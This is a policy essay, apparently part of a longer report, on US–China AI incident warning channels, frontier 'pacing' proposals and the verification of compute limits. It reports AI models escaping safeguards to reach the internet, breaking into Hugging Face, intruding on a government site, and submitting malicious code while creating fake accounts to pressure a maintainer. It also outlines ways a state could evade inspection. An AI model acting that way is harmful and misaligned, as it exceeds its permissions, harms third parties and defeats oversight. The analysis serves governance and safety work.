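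The tester has the opposite worry, that a developer running the model on its own computers can see the secret tasks. According to Bucknall and colleagues, early experiments suggest that a sealed testing system could keep test data private. Until such systems are reliable, testers could use tasks they are willing to give up afterwards.

Even on these terms, an American company is unlikely to let Chinese testers examine its best closed model, and American export rules might not allow it. Singapore could be a go-between, since it has led joint tests and sent people to the Shanghai meeting. Each country's testers could start more simply by examining their own companies' closed models with a common method, exchanging the results, and checking each other's open models directly. China would get less from this, because anyone can download most of its leading models while the best American ones stay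 closed. To make the exchange fair, the United States would have to offer more detailed evidence about its closed models than it asked for in return.

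## Setting up a warning channel for AI incidents

Shared tests can find a dangerous skill before a developer releases a model. Governments also need a way to contact each other after a model has done damage, especially when the damage is in another country. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for this, but they have published very little about how it will work.

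### The talks of 2026

Xiao (2026) notes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that the United States and China held official talks on AI in May 2024, then held no more for over two years. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to resume them. Bessent said at the time that the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, such as criminal groups. Quartz (2026) reported that by July, China was asking for technical rather than political talks.

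On 20 September, Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in Manhattan that each government tell the other about AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the talks excluded chip export controls, although Beijing has long wanted to reopen that issue (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). China's commerce ministry called this round the first AI dialogue and placed it under the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times, 2026, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*).

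Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and each government published its own account of what the leaders had agreed. ChinaTechNews quotes both accounts in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US–China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China–US AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
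| What the channel is for | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use it, but the Chinese text kept the usual term. The difference may be only a matter of taste, but it could cause confusion later if American officials take "SI incidents" to mean those involving the most advanced models, while Chinese officials include deepfakes and other everyday misuse.

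The governments differ more clearly on where the talks should lead. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson stressed the central role of the United Nations (Xinhua, *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部*, 2026), while Kratsios wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). But two governments can warn each other about an accident without agreeing on who should write global rules.

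Bessent explained the American aims in a speech on 10 November (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two sides to exchange testing methods, and said they had agreed on a direct channel for serious incidents.

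Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control. The next day, Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's account mentions neither that agreement nor the incident channel.

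It is unclear whether the promised November exchange took place. As of 17 November, the governments had not announced a date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so officials may count the leaders' conversation as the exchange. But a few remarks between presidents would not have settled the details the channel needs.

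### What the governments have not defined

The White House fact sheet does not define an incident. Neither government has said publicly who will staff the channel, how quickly a warning must arrive or what the receiving side should do with it. The status of the September deal is also a little uncertain. Brown (2026) wrote a week later, in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*, that Bessent still planned to propose the notification process.

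Commentators in China have noticed these gaps. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post from an account linked to Chinese state television, calls for firm rules on which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what to do if a government fails to report. The post presents these rules as a realistic topic for the November exchange, but the person it cites from the Chinese negotiating side said only that the two countries planned to make progress on specific issues.

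The choice of office to run the channel is important. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side in earlier AI talks, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. In 2026 the Treasury took over, and China handled the September round through its trade officials. Treasury and trade officials can negotiate a channel, but they are the wrong people to explain a computer break-in in the middle of the night. When a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry in October when the dialogue would meet, a spokesperson referred the reporter to the responsible department without naming it, according to 华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*.

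Speed depends only partly on the channel. The total time before a warning arrives is

T = d + r + g + m,

where d is the time the developer takes to notice the incident, r the time it takes to tell its government, g the time officials need to decide, and m the time the message takes to arrive. A hotline shortens only m. California gives developers up to 15 days to report most critical incidents, and no federal law requires them to tell Washington within hours. A US government that promised China a prompt warning would therefore depend on companies volunteering the news.

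### What made earlier hotlines work

EconoTimes reports that Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, compares the planned channel with Cold War contacts between Washington and Moscow. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, their messages could take hours to arrive. The two governments opened a direct line the following year. It carried text, which gave each side time to translate and think, and operators tested it every hour.

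In June 1967, during the Arab–Israeli war, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty. President Lyndon Johnson used the Washington–Moscow hotline to tell Soviet leaders that American aircraft were heading to the ship only to investigate. Soviet commanders might otherwise have concluded that the United States was joining the war. Governments would use an AI warning channel in the same way, to explain an alarming event before the other government guesses at its cause.

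Washington and Moscow later made such warnings routine. In 1971 they promised to notify each other immediately of any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. In 1988 they opened Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, whose staff worked around the clock. The staff mostly exchanged ordinary notices under arms treaties, so they already knew the equipment and procedures when something unusual happened. In 2013 the two governments agreed to use the same link for cyber incidents. In 2016 the Obama administration used it to make an accusation as well as a warning, telling Russia not to interfere in the American election.

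American and Chinese officials have had working communications equipment but have not always used it. In 2001, after a Chinese fighter jet collided with an American surveillance plane, American diplomats spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials. The two countries agreed on a telephone link between their defence ministries in 2008. In August 2022, China cancelled several military talks in protest at a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

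A call between ministers is a political gesture, so a government can easily protest by refusing one. An alert about a runaway AI agent should therefore go first to a duty officer who can confirm receipt without asking a minister.

Military contacts have since improved. A crisis communication working group met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026, according to *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (Global Times, 2026). Naval officers discussed maritime safety in Shanghai later that month, according to *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (Global Times, 2026). The governments also plan a memorandum on military crisis communication, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026). All this happened while relations were warm, so it is weak evidence that anyone would answer in a crisis.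 But regular meetings do help officials get to know the people they would be calling. The Institute for Security and Technology likewise calls for "a habit of talking" in *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026).

### A possible design

A channel that drew on this experience would need six things:

1. A threshold. A government sends an alert if an AI system has entered, or may soon enter, computers in the other country without permission, and the system could do serious harm there or look like a deliberate attack.
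2. A fixed first message. It gives the time, the systems affected, whether the AI is still running, whether anyone can stop it, what the sender does not yet know and when the next message will come.
3. Authentication. Officials exchange digital keys in person beforehand and sign every message with them. The receiver confirms an alert by a second route, such as a call to the embassy, and both sides send test messages every day.
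4. Technical contacts. Each government names a team, on duty at all hours, that can read network records and speak to the developer. The diplomats receive a copy but do not have to approve the conversation.
5. Follow-up. The sender provides updates until both sides agree that the incident is over, and a written explanation within 30 days.
6. Protection of secrets. Messages leave out model weights, test tasks and the names of uninvolved customers. Each side promises to use what it receives only to contain the incident.

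The threshold for issuing a warning will be the hardest part to agree on. The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University warns that other governments could easily mistake AI-enabled cyber incidents for intentional escalation, which is a reason to base the threshold on whether an incident looks like an attack as well as on the damage it does. Unofficial talks have already done some of the preparation. In *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held*, the center describes American and Chinese experts working through scenarios to sort risks into tiers and clarify what each side means by "loss of control".

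To keep the urgent line free, governments could report less serious incidents through the technical contacts, for example within 72 hours. They could raise a newly discovered dangerous AI capability at the regular dialogue if nobody has misused it.

### Testing the threshold on real incidents

Several incidents in 2026 show where this threshold works and where it doesn't, including the break-in at Hugging Face and Claude's attacks on three organisations, which prompted the European Commission's inquiries. OpenAI also said one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian government website for health statistics during an exercise in June. The company found no evidence that the model had reached records about individual patients, according to EconoTimes.

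UK AISI also had an incident in July, while testing a Claude model's hacking skills. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. UK AISI says in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no harm resulted.

Only one of these cases directly involved both the United States and China, and it went in the opposite direction. Bessent told Axios that the Chinese model Kimi had sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic, and that this had helped convince Beijing of how powerful the technology is.

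| Incident | Would it have required a US–China alert? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI model enters an Australian government site | No, but it would have if the site had been Chinese |
| OpenAI models break into Hugging Face | Perhaps, since Chinese developers publish their models there |
| Claude attacks three organisations | Only if at least one was in China |
| Claude submits malicious code during a British test | Only if the code was likely to reach Chinese users |
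| Kimi sends Chinese data to Anthropic | Not an urgent one, though a quiet notice would have made sense |

Most of these incidents would not have triggered an alert between Washington and Beijing, which is reasonable for a line reserved for emergencies. But they also show the limits of a channel with only two members. Australia would have needed the warning about its health site. In the British case, the testers were in one country and the model's developer in another, and the software could have had users anywhere. Other governments would need to join the channel or build similar ones.

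In the Kimi case, an American company received the data and may have known about the incident before anyone in China did. The same could happen with any open-weight model running on other people's computers. Bessent has described a channel through which each government reports incidents involving its own models. Each side should therefore also be able to report incidents involving the other's models, and to ask whether a suspicious intrusion came from one of them.

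### One alert from start to finish

Suppose an American company is testing an agent's hacking skills on a Friday night. A mistake in the test network lets the agent reach the internet, and it enters the computers of a port operator in Ningbo, China.

| Time after the escape | What happens |
|---|---|
| 3 hours | The company notices strange traffic and stops the agent |
| 4 hours | It calls the government's technical contact |
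| 5 hours | The American duty officer decides that the incident meets the threshold and sends an alert |
| 5 hours 10 minutes | The Chinese duty officer checks the signature and confirms receipt |
| 6 hours | The two technical teams speak, and the port operator disconnects the affected machines |
| 12 hours | The American side sends an update with a full list of the machines the agent reached |
| 30 days | It sends a written explanation |

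The first message could be short: "An AI system under test entered computers at a port operator in Ningbo. Nobody ordered this. The company has stopped the system. We do not yet know whether it left anything behind. Our technical contact is available now, and we will write again within two hours."

The Chinese government still has to decide whether to believe this, because a country that had attacked the port on purpose could send the same message as an excuse. The odds that the incident was an accident, once the message has arrived, are

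odds before the message × (chance of this message after an accident ÷ chance of this message after an attack).

A statement that an AI incident was an accident is more convincing if it comes with a full list of the machines the agent reached, because an attacker would rarely give up its access. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Chinese officials at first consider an accident and an attack equally likely. If the United States would send a bare statement after 90 percent of accidents and 45 percent of attacks, receiving one raises the odds of an accident to 2 to 1, so officials should still see a one in three chance of an attack. If it would send a full list after 90 percent of accidents but only 5 percent of attacks, receiving one raises the odds to 18 to 1, and the chance of an attack falls to about 5 percent. The technical contacts matter so much because an apology alone is easy to fake.

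The teams would face an awkward decision if the agent got in through a flaw that nobody else knows about. The port operator would need the details to close the flaw, but those details would also give the Chinese government a hacking tool. American officials could instead tell the software's maker, which could send a fix to all its customers. The officials could ask the port to keep the machines offline until the fix arrives.

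### Objections

AI agents misbehave often, and if every failed test produced an alert, officials would soon stop paying attention. A strict threshold and a slower route for minor incidents should prevent most false alarms. A false alarm also does little damage if the first message clearly separates what the sender knows from what it suspects. Governments should worry more about unreported incidents, since a company has commercial and legal reasons to decide that an embarrassing incident was not serious enough to report.

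Intelligence services could also use the channel to learn about each other. An alert reveals something about what a developer is testing, and a reply reveals how well the victim can detect intruders. The fixed form limits this but cannot prevent it. According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks cooperation could begin with small exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, though he warns that distrust could get in the way. In the Ningbo example, China might have found the intrusion anyway, and reporting it would have harmed the United States much less than Chinese retaliation for an attack that never happened.

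The history of American calls to Beijing suggests that China might not answer. A written message is more robust than a telephone call because it delivers its information even if nobody replies. Daily test messages would also expose a broken or abandoned line before anyone needed it. But no design can make a government respond when its leaders have decided to show anger by staying silent. The sender should therefore contain the incident without counting on help.

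The objection that talks will replace action is harder to answer. A hotline lets leaders announce progress without restricting any developer, and it does nothing until a model has escaped or attacked someone. Bessent told Axios that executives who fear losing control of their models "should slow down", but the channel does not require them to. The channel is still worth having because even carefully controlled tests can go wrong, and it does not prevent the governments from also agreeing on binding limits.

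A serious channel would also require domestic reporting rules. The US government cannot warn China within hours unless American developers report incidents to it within hours, and the same is true of the Chinese government and its developers. Whether the governments adopt such rules will be a better sign of their intentions than another joint statement. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. By then, the two governments could at least name the offices responsible for answering warnings and exchange a first test message.

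## Agreeing on limits and checking that they are kept

A warning channel comes into use after an AI system has escaped or done damage. In 2026 the heads of several leading developers asked for a limit that would apply earlier, on how fast anyone makes these systems more capable. Rivals would have to agree on what to measure. They would also need verification, meaning ways to check that each side is keeping the agreement. By early December companies had proposed several measures, but the United States and China had not agreed on any of them.

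### What to limit

| Limit | What it would stop | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute, such as 10²⁶ operations per model | The largest training runs | Better methods that need less compute |
| Pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text | Stronger base models, however cheaply a company trains them | Gains from later stages of training |
| Automated AI research | A cycle in which each model speeds up work on the next | Research by people or by older models |
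| Deployment | Misuse by customers | Accidents inside the company |
| Dangerous capabilities | Any model with the listed skills | Skills that nobody tested for |

Compute is the easiest of these to count, but a cap of 10²⁶ operations would be too loose. It would have allowed most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, many by a wide margin, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

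On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss. Developers would agree not to go below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. The loss is

L = −average of ln p,

where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. The related figure e^L is called perplexity. A model with a perplexity of 4 is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower is better, and the number improves whether a company uses more chips or cleverer methods.

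Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss is an excellent research tool but has three drawbacks as a limit, which 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) describes in detail. First, loss leaves out gains from reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability scale. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, although it is the weaker model. Second, companies could change their training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. Third, the limit might lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce misaligned behaviour.

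The second drawback is serious for a treaty. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out that a company could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z, which would comply with the limit because it would predict ordinary text badly. They still think the limit would do some good alongside other measures, and Kaplan roughly agrees.

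A limit on deployment would miss the models that developers keep to themselves. Anthropic's charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November, and the November model is well ahead of anything the company sells. Limits on dangerous capabilities can cover such models if testers have access to them. *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, describes a scheme in which a developer whose model fails a safety test pauses and tells its rivals, who pause related work too. But by the time the model fails the test, it already exists and someone could steal it.

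### The proposals of 2026

On 28 July, employees of the leading American AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development in case that ever became necessary. More than 1,200 had signed it by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI backed the idea in a statement quoted by the blogger Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

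In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and asked the industry to slow down now. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that the agents that broke into Hugging Face had shown what a badly aligned group of models might do. He fears that such a group could take over much of the internet within six to 12 months. He thinks an extra year or two of safety research would greatly reduce the danger.

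He proposed three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with an employee's access, as supervisors do in some banks. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democracies would seek an agreement with China and other authoritarian states, while keeping export controls on chips.

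On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned this into an outline for an American law. Michael Parekh's *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026) summarises its terms, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

1. A company assesses the risks each time it starts training a frontier model or using one internally.
2. The government or licensed testers examine models, and can block training as well as release.
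3. Outside evaluators work inside the company.
4. The company waits before using a much stronger model to improve the next one.
5. A model that reaches a set level of capability cannot go ahead without matching gains in safety and security.

Amodei suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days for the fourth rule, but Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days for itself, as Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports. If a company trains a new frontier model every six months, a 14-day wait keeps each model out of capability research for 8 percent of the cycle, and a 90-day wait for about half. The previous model can continue that research during the wait. Anthropic calls its wait an experiment and may lengthen it.

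Anthropic also made a larger sacrifice by postponing pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, after one of them got around its safeguards and reached the internet. On the day Amodei's second essay came out, OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on how intelligent AI may become, to be revised over time, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.

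In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose capping the share of a company's compute that goes to capabilities research, a limit that an accountant could audit. Each company would log every job on its chips, sort the jobs by purpose and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. In their example of a company without a cap, 64 percent of compute goes to capabilities research and 19 percent to serving customers. A capped company could use the rest of its compute for customers or safety work. Dean and Larsen estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an explosive speed-up in AI research by about a year.

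Companies would have a strong incentive to relabel research as something else. For this reason, Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than let real research escape the cap. Dean and Larsen think thorough auditing could hold the error to about 6 percent. If that is a share of all the company's compute, a company that reported using 15 percent for capabilities research might really be using 21 percent, two-fifths more than the rule allows.

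### The critics

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, told Anthropic and OpenAI in September to slow down on their own and stop asking for anything in return. He wants product liability to discipline developers and opposes requiring government approval, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Amodei wants both liability and regulation. Liability works well when a court can trace the harm and the company can pay for it, but it is a weak deterrent against a disaster that would cost more than the company is worth.

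Others distrust the source of the proposal. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race is dangerous but doubts that the industry should police itself, and notes that Anthropic is currently winning. A limit that froze today's rankings would therefore benefit Anthropic. That is a good reason for someone else to set the limit, but it doesn't justify rejecting limits altogether.

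In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz supports the proposed rules but considers even Anthropic's idea of good practice "woefully inadequate" for systems much more intelligent than people.

### Borrowing from nuclear control

None of these plans specifies in detail who would check that China keeps to the limits, or who would check the United States on China's behalf. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) adapts two nuclear institutions to the task.

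An International AI Agency would be modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sets standards, inspects nuclear sites and helps countries use nuclear energy peacefully. The new agency would do the same for frontier AI, starting with joint testing and common standards, then adding remote monitoring and finally inspections of data centres. A "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, would allow only countries whose AI rules the agency had certified to import advanced chips.

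Critics of the nuclear comparison say that governments do not agree on the danger, that software is too intangible to inspect, and that the International Atomic Energy Agency has failed anyway. Belfield answers that testing will produce evidence about the danger, that training requires buildings full of expensive hardware, and that most assessments of the agency are favourable. The answer about hardware is the strongest, because only one to three companies in the world can perform many of the steps in making AI chips, while each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's control list has six to 59 manufacturers.

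Belfield assumes that progress will keep depending on ever more compute, and says the plan would be much less attractive otherwise. Anthropic's 2026 models used modest compute, which counts against that assumption. The offer of chips has also become less valuable to China, which makes more of its own each year, though its developers still badly want American ones. The United States could trade chips for inspections, but under Amodei's plan it would keep its export controls and so give up the best thing it has to offer.

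The Toda Peace Institute wants the United Nations to start designing verification before the next big jump in AI capabilities, and to give a leading role to the countries most exposed to biological and cyber attacks. Those countries have a fair claim to be heard, but a larger group usually takes longer to agree on inspection rules.

### Ways to check

Inspectors would start from a declaration in which each side lists its large data centres, their owners and their chips. The declaration would not prove compliance by itself, but it would make any undeclared large site a breach, and inspectors would not have to show what the site was for.

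Chip counts make the list harder to falsify. In Belfield's scheme, every advanced chip has a unique number in a registry, sellers record each change of owner, and auditors ask to see randomly chosen chips.

Electricity use can reveal a large computing site and give some idea of what it is doing. A traditional training run keeps thousands of chips near full power for weeks, while the power used to serve customers rises and falls with demand during the day. Reinforcement learning makes the two harder to tell apart, because the model spends much of its training generating answers, as it does for customers.

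A chip could also keep a record of its own work. One design has four steps:

1. From time to time, the chip stores a short fingerprint of the weights in its memory. Nobody can work out the weights from the fingerprint.
2. The developer keeps the full record of the training run, including code and data.
3. Inspectors choose a few fingerprints and ask the developer to repeat those stretches of training on a sealed computer that both sides trust.
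4. If the results match, the developer has described that part of the run truthfully. If a fingerprint fits nothing in the record, the chip was doing something else.

Belfield describes a simpler idea, in which an auditor sends puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with a secret training run. The auditor learns only whether the chip was busy.

| Method | What it detects | What it reveals | Does it work today? |
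|---|---|---|---|
| Declared data centres | Large sites missing from the list | Where a country's computing power is | Yes, if governments agree |
| Chip counts | Chips that have left their declared site | Who buys how many | Partly; smuggled chips leave no reliable trail |
| Power use | Large sites and sudden changes in their work | Little beyond the site's size and activity | For very large sites; poorly for small ones |
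| On-chip records | Training runs that differ from the declared ones | Some code and data, unless the checking computer is secure | No; rivals have no tested system they both trust |
| Inspections | Hidden or altered hardware | The site's layout and security | Yes for counting hardware; checking its work is harder |
| Evaluators inside companies | Mislabelled research and broken promises | Research plans and unreleased models | Anthropic has begun; nobody does it between rival states |
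| Whistleblowers | Secret projects and false records | Whatever the person chooses to tell | Sometimes, where the law protects them |
| Intelligence | Secret sites, purchases and plans | The spying country's sources, if it publishes its proof | Yes, but not reliably |

The methods that need the least trust, such as satellite images and intelligence, show little about what chips are computing. On-chip records and resident evaluators show much more, but they need either new technology or more access than the United States and China have ever given each other. A first agreement would therefore have to limit something that inspectors can check from outside, such as the number of chips in one place.

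### A secret training run

Suppose the two governments cap training at 10²⁶ operations per model, and one of them builds a cluster it does not declare. The calculation makes these assumptions:

- Each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, about the level of Nvidia's H100.
- The run uses 40 percent of that speed and never stops.
- Each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server, network and cooling.
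- The run starts from nothing, and every stage of training counts towards the cap.

The time to reach the cap is

t = cap / (number of chips × 10¹⁵ × 0.4).

For 10,000 chips, that is 10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁸) = 25 million seconds, or 289 days.

| Undeclared chips | Power | Time to reach 10²⁶ | Time to reach 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 4.5 megawatts | 32 months | 3 months |
| 10,000 | 15 megawatts | 9.5 months | 29 days |
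| 30,000 | 45 megawatts | 3 months | 10 days |
| 100,000 | 150 megawatts | 29 days | 3 days |

Chips two and a half times as fast, roughly the level of Nvidia's newer B300, would cut 289 days to 116.

Inspectors looking for the 10,000-chip cluster would have more than nine months to notice about 1,250 servers drawing 15 megawatts. They probably could not identify it from its power use alone, because many ordinary data centres and factories use that much. Belfield expected the largest training runs of 2030 to need five gigawatts, over 300 times as much.

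The chip registry would be a better place to look. Suppose the country has declared a million chips and has secretly moved 10,000 of them, or 1 percent. If inspectors ask to see n chips chosen at random, their chance of finding at least one missing is

1 − 0.99ⁿ.

With 300 chips, the chance is 95 percent. Inspectors need the right to see any chip at short notice, before anyone can bring it back. The check cannot detect a secret cluster built from smuggled or domestically made chips that never entered the registry, so an agreement would also need inspectors at the chip factories on both sides.

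The fourth assumption leaves a bigger gap, because a developer could train a model legally in a declared data centre, stop just below the cap, copy the weights to the secret site and continue training there. The model would exceed the cap almost at once, and the 289 days would then be the time needed to double its training compute, not to reach the cap. To catch this, inspectors would need to track the weights as well as the chips, which is hard because a copy of the weights fits on a few hard drives.

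### When each side would keep the limit

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the problem to a well-known game, in which two players both do better by cooperating but each is tempted to cheat. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each country gets 3 if both keep the limit and 1 if both break it. If only one breaks it and nobody notices, that country gets ahead by as many months as the other will need to catch up. Each month is worth an extra 1/6 to the country that is ahead and costs the one behind 1/2. With a lag of six months, the payoffs are as follows, with country A's first:

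| | B keeps the limit | B breaks the limit |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the limit | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A breaks the limit | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever B does, A gains by breaking the limit, and the same is true for B. Both therefore end up with 1.

Now suppose that the other side detects a breach in time with probability p and abandons the limit too, so that both get 1. With a lag of L months, a country that cheats alone can expect

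(1 − p)(3 + L/6) + p.

That is no better than the 3 it gets by keeping the limit when

p ≥ L / (12 + L).

Verification has to catch at least a fifth of cheats if the lag is three months, a third if it is six months, and half if it is 12 months.

| Chance of detection | Lag | If the rival keeps the limit | If the rival breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 months | Break (4 against 3) | Break (1 against 0) |
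| 50% | 6 months | Keep (3 against 2.5) | Break (1 against 0.5) |
| 50% | 3 months | Keep (3 against 2.25) | Keep (1.25 against 1) |

In the middle row, good verification makes the agreement possible but does not guarantee it, because each side keeps the limit only if it expects the other to. A short lag removes that problem in this example, because being cheated is less harmful to a side than starting a race. The numbers would be different for a government that believed even a three-month lead could be decisive.

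The two calculations also show that a cap tight enough to slow today's developers would need much faster inspections than a loose one. If inspectors have a 10 percent chance of finding the 10,000-chip cluster in any month, they have a 63 percent chance of finding it before it reaches 10²⁶ operations, which is enough to deter cheating at a six-month lag. With a cap of 10²⁵, the run takes less than a month and the chance falls to about 10 percent, which is far too low to deter cheating.

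### Would a limit last?

Better algorithms weaken any fixed cap on compute. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, as one outside estimate suggests, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train now will take 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two. The 10,000 secret chips could then train it in 48 days a year from now and in eight days two years from now. Governments could lower the cap each year, but they would have to detect increasingly short training runs.

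This is a strong objection to relying on compute alone. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an evaluator at METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, making a similar point in favour of Pachocki's measure. Capping the compute for research is a better answer than capping single training runs. Researchers need many experiments to find better algorithms, so a research cap would slow the progress that undermines it. But a research cap is harder to verify, because inspectors have to know what each job is for.

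More countries can also reach the frontier as the cost falls. A cluster of 3,800 chips, the number Mistral used for Large 4, would need about 25 months to reach 10²⁶ operations under the assumptions above. After a year of sixfold progress, the same cluster could train an equally capable model in about four months. A treaty between the United States and China would then leave out some countries that needed to join. Belfield replies that five to ten companies still matter most and that nearly everyone depends on the same few chip makers, which could refuse to supply a country that stayed outside the treaty. Refusing to supply chips would work for some years, until several countries could make good chips themselves.

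The objection with the most political force is that whoever slows down first gives up the lead. Anthropic argues that democracies must stay ahead of China and should not waste their advantage in compute. Amodei rejects a full pause partly for this reason. He puts the American lead over China at no more than six to 12 months most of the time, so Anthropic's six-week delay is about an eighth to a quarter of it. The delay matters more against Anthropic's nearest rivals, which are American. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where those companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026).

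One company can therefore tolerate a short delay, and the United States can probably tolerate a somewhat longer one if the law binds all its developers equally. Neither can delay every model unless China slows down too. Mowshowitz replies that the United States has other ways to hold China back, mainly controls on chips. But those controls give China a reason to suspect that any proposed limit is another attempt to keep it behind, so the United States would have to accept inspections of its own data centres to be believed.

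The United States and China can work on ways to check a limit before either accepts one. The think tank IFP recommends that the United States use its new AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, and that countries with national AI institutes develop the technology together. The two governments could each offer one ordinary data centre with older chips for a trial, and let the other's engineers try to hide a training run in it.
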